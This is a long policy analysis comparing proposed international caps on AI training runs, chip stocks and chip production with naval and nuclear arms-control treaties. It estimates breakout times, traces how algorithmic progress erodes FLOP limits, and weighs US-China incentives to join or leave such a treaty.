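| **Production:** equal ceiling of 6 million a year | A at once, B when its additions have grown sixfold | Grows until B reaches the ceiling, then stays constant | Stocks, until retirements equal additions |
| **Production:** B may acquire half of A's additions | B, when its additions have tripled | Grows to 23 million in five years if B uses its full share, while the ratio tends to 2 to 1 | Both parties' additions and stocks, if A keeps expanding |
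| **Production:** A frozen, headroom for B to 3 million a year | A at once, B when its additions have tripled | Keeps growing, while the ratio tends to 2 to 1 | Stocks, until retirements equal additions |

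## What naval and nuclear treaties chose to count

Arms negotiators have also had to choose whether to limit single items, total holdings or production. The 1922 limits on warships left cruisers uncounted and the 1972 limits on missile launchers left warheads uncounted, and rivals went on competing in both. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests led to a long dispute over measurement. A ban on making the material for nuclear bombs, under discussion since the 1990s, has stalled partly over whether to include existing stocks.

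### Battleships and cruisers

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), better known as the Washington Naval Treaty, limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in three ways. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons in total, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The parties also abandoned their building programmes and, apart from a few listed exceptions, could build new capital ships only as replacements. The limit per ship resembles a cap on AI training runs, the limit on total tonnage resembles a cap on national compute stocks, and the building stop resembles a cap on chip production.

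Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate limits, including a total, but cruisers, the fast ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade, had no limit on their number or total tonnage. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard size and competed to build cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Britain, Japan and the United States tried to agree on totals in Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain wanted 70 cruisers for its long trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ships. Only the London treaty of 1930 closed the gap:

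| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Cruisers with large guns (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
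| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The cruiser rule of 1922 was like a cap on training runs without a cap on national compute stocks. Such a cap would give developers a similar reason to make every important run as large as the rules allow and to do as many as possible.

Minimum sizes created another gap. The Washington treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons, much as Nvidia later designed the H20 to stay below US export thresholds. The London treaty removed this exemption while the ship was under construction. The parties also had no inspectors and relied on each other's declared tonnages. Japan's *Myōkō*-class cruisers were about a tenth heavier than the limit.

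Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because the Americans would have to reduce theirs, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, so the US fleet would have had to fight far from well-equipped ports. But many Japanese officers believed Japan needed 70 per cent of US strength to defend the western Pacific, and resented a ratio that marked it as inferior. The London terms caused a political crisis in Tokyo, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi a few months after the signing.

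In 1934 Japan demanded the same overall ceiling for all the main naval powers, but Britain and the United States refused. That December Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The ratio was one cause, along with Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931 and the power its army and navy had gained over civilian governments. A stock ratio between the United States and China could meet the same objection, because a government may accept a lower allowance when its industry is weak and reject it once it thinks it can build more.

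The comparison between warships and AI chips is weakest on lifespan. The later *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps), which Japan did not join, classed capital ships as over-age only after 26 years. Battleships also took years to build, in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch. A tonnage total could therefore stay meaningful for a decade, while an AI chip may be outdated in a few years.

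Battleships had no civilian use either, but merchant ships could be converted into warships. The negotiators of 1922 therefore prohibited preparing merchant ships for weapons in peacetime, except for strengthening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. AI chips need no such conversion, so an AI treaty could not use a similar rule. The naval rules on exports would be easier to copy. Shipyards had to keep to the same size limits when they built for other countries, and no party could sell or give its warships to a foreign navy. Chip-exporting countries could likewise agree not to supply a non-member with compute that the treaty would bar them from installing themselves.

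### Missile launchers and warheads

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year interim agreement after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of missile launchers in each country's stock, with some freedom to exchange one type for another. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement froze launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at 1,054 US and 1,618 Soviet silos. The United States could increase its submarine launch tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one.

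Launchers were convenient to count because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and that number was changing. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) allowed one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States had begun testing MIRVs in 1968 and deploying them in 1970, and the agreement did not restrict them.

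Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, compiled yearly estimates. Adding their figures for land-based and submarine missiles gives these totals, without bombers:

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
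| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |
| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 2,378 | 9,292 |

From the end of 1972 to the end of 1979, the two countries' combined number of launchers rose 9 per cent, while their warheads more than doubled, from 6,033 to 13,235. The Soviet warhead figures are less certain, because Norris and Cochran had to assume how many each missile carried.

US officials had expected this. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) takes its title from a 1969 warning by Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency. Smith wanted to ban MIRVs because he thought any weapon left out of an agreement would attract the competition. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, also expected the competition to move to technology, but thought the United States would win it. He told senators in 1972 that the US lead in warheads would last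 for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He was right, according to Norris and Cochran's figures. The United States still had almost twice as many missile warheads as the Soviet Union at the end of 1977, though the Soviet Union had more by 1985.

The qualities that the treaties did not count were also the hardest to estimate. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archives to check US intelligence estimates. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missiles in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Some US projections reached 14,000 by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number that Norris and Cochran later gave for 1985. US analysts also thought that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within about 220 to 280 metres of their targets, but Soviet tests showed about 350 to 400 metres.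 The United States responded to the apparent threat with new missiles, including the MX and Trident II.

The timing suggests that SALT I did less to spur the arms race than Kieninger argues. The number of US missile warheads had already doubled between 1970 and 1972, before the freeze could have caused it. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later defended MIRVs as a cheap way to modernise the missiles and a hedge against Soviet missile defences, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016). The United States therefore had reasons to build them without any treaty. The freeze allowed MIRVs but barred the alternative of building more silos.

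A freeze on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness. Counting H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips, but not for better algorithms. A missile can lift only so many warheads (ten on the largest Soviet type), whereas nobody knows of a comparable limit on algorithmic progress. New missiles also needed flight tests that the other side could observe, but a company can install better software without any visible sign. Chips are also much easier to move or hide than silos.

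The 1991 START treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so the parties could count missiles and multiply to get a warhead total. It also allowed inspections to check the result. An AI treaty could similarly assign a TPP value to each chip model, so the parties could calculate total performance without measuring every chip.

Negotiators took eight years to correct the original choice for cruisers and nineteen for warheads. AI negotiators could not wait that long if compute sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, because sales would increase almost a hundredfold in five years. War on the Rocks notes that New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, and that the great powers have little interest in new agreements. It expects them to be reluctant to accept constraints while AI's military value is uncertain, and expects cheating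 to be hard to detect because AI has so many uses.

### The size of a nuclear test

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a cap on training runs. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not limit the number of tests. Ifft, who was deputy head of the US delegation, describes the talks in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The negotiators produced the treaty in five weeks, in time for Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to sign it in July 1974.

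Military needs largely determined the threshold. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. Experts considered all three levels easy to monitor from outside the testing country. The limit was still restrictive, since Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above it between 1972 and 1976.

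Many large tests took place after the signing, because the limit did not apply until 1976. In those two years, the United States tested designs at roughly two to seven times the threshold. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had provided enough data for the MX and Trident II warheads. If governments announced a cap on training runs long before it took effect, developers could likewise carry out runs above the cap in the meantime.

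A test of 150 kilotons is easy to detect, because seismic stations around the world record it. The argument was about its exact size. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude from the height of the recorded waves, then convert it to a yield with a formula:

Magnitude = A + B × log(yield in kilotons) + correction for the site

A and B are constants derived from tests of known yield. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The US value of B was secret, but if it were 0.75, for illustration, an error of 0.1 in magnitude would change the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.36. A test of exactly 150 kilotons could then be estimated at anywhere from 110 to 204 kilotons.

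The site correction caused the worst disagreement. Hot rock deep below the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, while the rock below the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. A formula based on Nevada therefore overestimates the yield of Soviet tests. US scientists had known about this effect since the 1960s. When they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

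To remedy this, the treaty required both sides to exchange the yields of past tests and details of the local geology, but only when they ratified it. They did not ratify it, partly because US critics accused the Soviet Union of cheating, an accusation that was harder to refute without the exchange. Both governments promised to respect the limit anyway, and for years they did so without the agreed verification. British seismologists accounted better for geology and estimated lower yields, which US officials eventually accepted.

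Van der Vink and Paine conclude that, with the best available correction to the measurements, all the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. They think technical doubts mainly served US administrations that did not want further limits on testing. Ifft is more cautious about compliance and says that nobody outside knows whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident. The parties had expected some accidents and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be a matter for consultation and would not count as violations.

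New talks in the late 1980s added a direct measurement. The inspecting side could put a cable in a hole near the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In August 1988, Soviet experts used their equipment at a test in Nevada, and a US team did the same in Kazakhstan in September. The two sides also agreed to site inspections and to seismic stations in each other's territory. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

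A training run would be harder to detect than a nuclear test because it leaves no seismic signal. Inspectors would have to discover that a run took place before they could argue about its size, as seismologists did about nuclear tests. A developer can also divide a run into stages that build on each other, whereas ten explosions of 15 kilotons do not add up to one of 150 kilotons. Better algorithms can make a FLOP limit obsolete, much as improved missile accuracy and better methods of extrapolating from small tests had made large tests less important by 1990.

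Joint experiments would be easier to copy. The United States and China could test a power probe or a guarded cluster on a declared run whose size both knew, before either depended on the method. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It draws on past cooperation and proposes turning general safety goals into specific claims that inspectors can check. It also cautions that the methods differ in maturity and need further testing. The threshold treaty adds a practical reason to exchange calibration data before ratification.

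Nuclear negotiators also had to deal with civilian explosions, which the Soviet Union used for work such as digging canals and putting out oil-well fires. They could not tell weapons tests from peaceful explosions by purpose, so they classified them by location. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere came under a companion treaty with the same limit of 150 kilotons for each device. An AI treaty could similarly count every job at certain sites as training, whatever the operator intended. At other sites, inspectors would still need evidence that no large run had taken place, such as limits on the links between groups of chips.

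### New bomb material and old stocks

A proposed fissile material cut-off treaty would ban production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons, which resembles a halt to AI chip production more than a cap on it. The United Nations General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993. In 1995, the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon found a formula for starting negotiations that let countries raise the issue of existing stocks. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, has never produced the treaty.

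Most nuclear powers want a treaty that bans only future production of fissile material for weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have already stopped producing it, so the ban would change little for them. Pakistan objects that such a treaty would make India's larger stocks a permanent advantage, and has used the consensus rule to block talks since 2009. Several countries without nuclear weapons also want the treaty to cover existing stocks, because otherwise it would stop stocks from growing without requiring any disarmament.

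Opponents of including stocks have an interest in keeping them, but they also have a practical argument. Nobody can reconstruct decades of production exactly. When the US government published its plutonium accounts in 1996, it could not account for 2.8 of the 111.4 tonnes it had made or acquired. Much of that may be measurement error or waste, but it would be enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Inspectors don't have to resolve such gaps to check that a known plant has closed, just as they can check a halt at chip factories without a complete inventory of old chips.

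China would have the same objection to a halt in chip production as Pakistan has to the cut-off, since the United States would keep a much larger stock. But the gap would shrink as chips wore out. Weapons plutonium, by contrast, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a cut-off would leave enough material for thousands of bombs indefinitely.

Civilian use complicates limits on chips more than limits on uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons, so a treaty can ban bomb material without stopping electricity production. An AI chip in a hospital's data centre has no such physical difference from one in a weapons laboratory.

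## Breakout time and the erosion of limits

A compute cap is stable if it meets three conditions. A violation must take longer to benefit the violator than the other parties need to notice and stop it. The number in the treaty must still mean roughly the same thing several years later. And each party must continue to prefer membership to cheating or leaving.

### How quickly a violation can succeed

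Breakout time runs from the decision to break a limit to the completion of whatever the limit should have prevented. For a training run, the computation itself takes:

Days = size of run ÷ (chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

Here 4 × 10^14 is the useful FLOP/s of one H100, which is 40 per cent of its peak speed, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| H100s on one run | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
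|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, at a hidden site | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 million, diverted from declared work | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites reliably find undisguised sites with more than about 10,000 H100s. A hidden site of that size could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP within a month. A 10^26 FLOP run would take the same site more than nine months, giving informants and intelligence agencies much longer to discover it.

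Diverting declared chips is far quicker but far more visible. A government that expelled the inspectors and put a million H100s on one job would reveal its intentions on the first day, yet it could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. The other parties would have to agree on a response and carry it out in that time. MIRI's proposed agreement provides for inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern, and for sanctions, cyber operations and finally the seizure or disabling of hardware. Sanctions seldom change a government's policy within a month, so the parties would soon be left with sabotage or force, which would risk war.

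Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. This is reassuring if a company violates the treaty, but a government that violates it also controls the switch. Four of the eight proposals they compare include kill switches, which would help against a government only if that government could not override them.

The legal limit can be set well below the point of danger. Suppose dangerous models begin at 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would cross the cap on the third day but would not reach 10^26 FLOP until day 290, so inspectors who noticed the breach early would have more than nine months to act. If a million chips were diverted instead, inspectors would have less than three days.

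Smaller stocks lengthen all these times in proportion. A country with 10 million H100s could in theory complete 10^27 FLOP in three days, while one with 100,000 would need 290 days. A treaty would have to hold a country's entire stock below about 79,000 H100s to guarantee that such a run took a full year. If stocks stay at today's size, a cap on training runs therefore gives very little warning of an open violation, however good the inspectors are.

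A production cap mainly stops the warning time from getting shorter. If a stock grew from 1 million H100-equivalents to 4 million, the time needed for 10^27 FLOP would fall from 29 days to about a week. A country that broke the production cap would gain compute slowly. If it had 10 million H100-equivalents and secretly doubled its yearly output from 6 million to 12 million, after a month it would have only about 5 per cent more compute than the treaty allowed. The other parties could also demand that it give up the extra chips, which would not work with a finished model because its owner can hide copies anywhere.

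Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their draft treaty leaves too many chips in existence. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips to preserve useful AI services, and relies on strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty. This demands a lot of both, because a country with a million H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour.

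### What a violator needs besides chips

The times in the table are optimistic for a violator because they assume it can start at full speed. Besides chips, it would need data, working software, engineers who have trained large models, a great deal of electricity and fast links between the chips. After the main run, it would need time for post-training and tests. To use a million chips, it would probably have to combine those of several companies across many sites. If preparation took two months and slow connections halved the efficiency of the run, 29 days would become about four months.

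But a run cap leaves most of this preparation legal. A developer may collect data, improve its network and test its design in small permitted runs, and the leading laboratories already employ the right engineers. The illegal part of a breakout could then last little longer than the prohibited training run. Limits on the links between groups of chips would help, because a violator would first have to rewire the site, and inspectors could see that work.

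A violator also has to run the finished model, but a secret site large enough to train it is usually large enough to run it too. A government with a few important uses in mind would need few chips. Even 10,000 H100s could generate up to 2 million tokens a second from a model with a trillion parameters.

### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would change its meaning quickly:

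| Years after signing | Compute that would have matched a 10^25 run at signing | Limit that would hold capability constant | H100s needed to break that limit in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,300 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,100 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 370 |

After three years, a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at signing, 27 times the original limit. That is more than half the estimated size of Grok 4's training run.

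The rate of progress is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, depending on the author and on what counts as progress. A narrow definition covers only better training algorithms, while a wider one adds better data, distillation and post-training. Estimates also depend on whether researchers measure how much further the best developer can get with the same compute or how little compute a follower needs to reproduce an older result. At tenfold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now would match a run of 10^28 FLOP today. At sixtyfold, it would match a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP after one year. The highest rates may not last for several years, but even one such year would make the limit almost meaningless.

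Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of average progress. They worry most about such jumps because there may be little warning, whereas everyone could see steady progress weakening the limit. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute still, and they concede that their agreement would not survive if one succeeded.

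Better algorithms also erode a stock cap in absolute terms. If they triple what a chip can do each year, 10 million H100-equivalents would do the work of 270 million after three years. Even if governments halted chip production and 17 per cent of chips failed each year, the 57 per cent left after three years would do about 15 times as much as the original stock. But if two rival countries both learn the new methods, the ratio of their computing capacity stays the same, so a stock cap can preserve the balance between them long after it has stopped preventing dangerous models.

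A stock cap may also slow the erosion, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that test their ideas. A run cap would not restrict nearly all of these experiments. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with little compute to find software improvements faster than those with a lot. Nobody knows how much a given cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress.

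As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden sites is the first check to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a check stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a violator that wants to finish its training run in 29 days now needs 100,000 H100s. At threefold progress a year, it would need only 10,000 after a little over two years, which is the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. Monitoring at declared sites holds up fairly well because inspectors watch each chip, though costs rise as more people become able to break the rules. Tracking new chips also holds up.

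### Lowering the limit and restricting research

The parties could agree in advance to lower the limit every year. The reduction would then be the default, so neither government could block it just by withholding consent. But the parties could easily choose the wrong rate. If the limit fell threefold a year while algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, then after three years developers could train models that would have needed 37 times the original limit when the agreement began. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the effective limit would be 70 per cent tighter than intended after the same period, and companies would have good reason to complain.

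A schedule can't account for sudden jumps in efficiency either. The emergency power in MIRI's agreement could be used to respond to a jump by changing the FLOP limits, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of banned research. But the treaty's technical body would have to know about the jump, and a developer that discovered a method seven times as efficient would have a strong reason to keep quiet, since announcing it would lead to a lower limit.

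Lower limits also bring inspection closer to ordinary computers. If the Scher draft's allowance of 16 H100s outside monitored sites shrank to a third of its size each year, it would be less than one H100 after three years. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that monitoring those computers would be feasible, and consider it undesirable in any case.

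For this reason they would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to track through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies. Developers could use only methods from an approved list in training runs large enough to need approval, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. MIRI would also bar members from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing such research anywhere, even in countries outside the treaty. Former AI developers would get funded positions in safer fields.

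These rules would still leave a lot of room for discovery. A cluster of 16 H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and runs below that size need no approval. A small team could therefore test a new idea without any inspector seeing the method. Companies also want more efficient algorithms to cut their costs, so it would be hard to ban the dangerous work without stopping harmless improvements. And if AI systems did much of the research themselves, counting human experts would become a poor check on it.

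Other objections are about freedom. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and acknowledge that a government could abuse a system that tracks researchers and centralises computing. They reply that a race to superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of a few people. This reply will persuade only readers who share their view of how close and how dangerous superintelligence is. Even so, someone who rejects research restrictions has to accept that a fixed FLOP limit will delay superintelligence by a few years at most.

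### Whether each party would rather stay

A party gains from trying to break out if:

Chance of success × gain > chance of failure × loss

The gain and the loss are measured against staying in the treaty. If the gain is three times the loss, a party needs only a 25 per cent chance of success to be tempted. A short breakout time raises that chance. MIRI warns that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it believed it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Other states with large stocks of chips might then abandon the treaty and join the race, because they could not be sure of stopping the first state.

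A state has less reason to break a cap if winning the AI race is itself dangerous. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That is easiest to believe if both governments think even the winner could lose control of its AI. If either thinks it could keep control, it will see restraint as giving up an enormous gain. A treaty's stability therefore depends partly on what the two governments believe about the technology, and inspectors cannot check those beliefs.

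#### Why China might refuse second place

In October 2026, shortly after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace, Simon Goldstein and Salib claimed that China will not accept permanent second place. This is a serious objection to a stock freeze, which would fix the present ratio of US to Chinese compute for as long as the treaty lasted. It has less force against a cap with headroom and very little against an equal ceiling. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib had proposed that both countries back a single laboratory, which would avoid a ranking altogether.

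Chinese commentary supports their claim. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who see American calls for a slowdown as a way to protect the US lead. One, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, adds that China is narrowing the gap in models and building power plants much faster than the United States. If China expects these advantages to grow, it has reason to wait rather than accept a ceiling now.

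Goldstein and Salib's answer is for the United States to threaten throttling, then drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. The latest chip controls suggest that throttling could hurt China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters abroad provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Tencent's president has admitted that the company's model training will slow down. Small laboratories such as DeepSeek are more exposed because they depend on new models to raise money.

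But the United States has already carried out part of the threat. It could now offer to relax the controls, but that would increase China's stock and reduce the American lead. If it keeps them, China has more reason to develop chips that no foreign government can withhold. Mint also reports possible ways around the new rules, such as renting compute in Japan or Kazakhstan. The threat is therefore likely to be strongest in the next few years, before Chinese chipmakers can replace the chips that the controls block.

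#### How much lead a slowdown would cost the United States

The US government has the opposite worry. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow down but argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, but nobody had a clear answer. If the United States always wants a larger lead, it will never think the time is right to sign. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that the fear of losing the race rests on a misreading of China's capabilities.

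ChinaTalk's December analysis concludes that if the United States cut its compute on its own, it would lose "a chunk" of its lead but probably not all of it. The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail by about seven months on average. It also uses the Institute for Progress's estimate that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should by itself produce a 13-month lead. Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead by distilling US models. They recover some more through other kinds of "drafting", ChinaTalk's term for following in the leader's slipstream, such as buying training data once it is cheap.

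The cost of a cut depends on how compute translates into time. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, 13 months come to about 3¼ months per doubling. This gives a rough estimate, if nothing else changes:

| Cut in US laboratories' compute | Remaining compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months |
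|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The result depends heavily on how Chinese laboratories learn from US models. ChinaTalk expects them to gain less when US laboratories slow down, because there are fewer new models to learn from, which favours the more optimistic column. If US laboratories halted completely, however, China could still copy their last models to catch up with the frontier, and would need its own discoveries only to go beyond it. Scher and colleagues expect that if the US paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

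If the United States froze its laboratories' compute while Chinese compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the 16-to-1 US advantage would disappear in about three years. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a single cut or a short slowdown than for a permanent limit on one side. It also rests on scarce evidence about distillation, and on past rates of progress that a slowdown would change. ChinaTalk's estimate of the true lead could be too low, since US laboratories often use their best models internally for months before releasing them; the author would add about two months for this.

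If the analysis is roughly right, the United States would risk less by signing than Bessent suggests, and could offer China some headroom. It also needs a treaty less because, according to ChinaTalk, it could regulate its own companies without one. China would gain less from staying outside the treaty while US laboratories slowed down, although it might still hope to overtake them in the long run.

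#### Leaving, and staying outside

A party can also leave legally. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others may still act against it afterwards if it pursues superintelligence. This is stricter than the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan left by giving two years' notice in 1934, after which it could build warships as it liked. But a country that wants to keep its chips is unlikely to help disable them, and it could finish a forbidden training run long before the 12 months ended. The rule would be more credible if the chips were taken out of service as soon as the state gave notice.

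Countries that never join could also make members want to leave. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next most advanced country caught up. MIRI proposes attracting outsiders with access to the members' computing clusters and punishing them with import bans on their AI services, but companies in those countries would lobby against joining, since they could profit from developing AI beyond the members' limits. Ageing chips help the members, because an outsider that can't buy new ones will slowly lose those it has. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the remaining chips will still be able to do more each year.

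## Proposals that combine several limits

A country with enough chips can break a cap on training runs within days, while a cap on stocks or production takes years to restrict training. The more detailed treaty proposals therefore combine limits, often including one mainly to make another enforceable. The proposals differ most on whether the world's AI compute should keep growing.

### A ban on large runs, with every large cluster under watch

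Scher and colleagues cap the size of training runs and use rules about chips to enforce the cap. Their ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the approval they require from 10^22, would mean little if developers could train out of sight. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must therefore be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at 40 per cent utilisation they are too slow to break the ban quickly:

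Time to reach 10^24 FLOP = 10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

The margin is much smaller for post-training, where the limit is 10^23 FLOP. One unmonitored cluster could reach that in six months. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time, so inspectors would also have to look for small clusters that cooperate.

Scher and colleagues keep their limits low because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and some models close to the 2025 frontier needed relatively little. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Someone who thinks that only runs as large as Grok 4's are dangerous could allow much larger private clusters, since the 16 H100s they allow would need about 2,500 years to repeat that run.

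The draft calls for tracking new chips so that nobody can smuggle them out of the monitored system. Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as a cap on chip production too, but its own outline describes only tracking and sets no national quotas for installed chips.

Quotas would add little to the agreement, which is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable while people keep using the AI that exists. If inspectors can see what every large cluster is doing, another million chips answering customers' questions would not undermine that aim. A quota would make those services scarcer and force the two governments to negotiate a ratio. The agreement is not meant to preserve the present balance either, since the paper lists the loss of the US lead as a drawback.

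Leaving stocks uncapped makes the treaty depend heavily on monitoring. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The parties would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections. The United States and China could each check compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the treaty's staff.

### A speed limit for clusters

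*A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and others, pairs its limit on total FLOP with a limit on the speed of a computing cluster. The second limit sets a minimum time for breaking the first:

Minimum time = run cap ÷ (speed limit × utilisation)

If the run cap is 10^27 FLOP and the parties want a violation to take at least a year, they must limit each cluster's peak speed to about 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, the speed of 79,000 H100s, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. Without a speed limit, an operator with a million H100s at one site could finish a run of that size in 29 days.

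Inspectors have more chances to notice a longer run. If a monthly inspection has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a forbidden run, a violator who needs one month will probably escape detection. Over twelve months, the chance of exposure rises to 93 per cent, if the inspections are independent. Inspectors can also check a speed limit without seeing any code, by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed.

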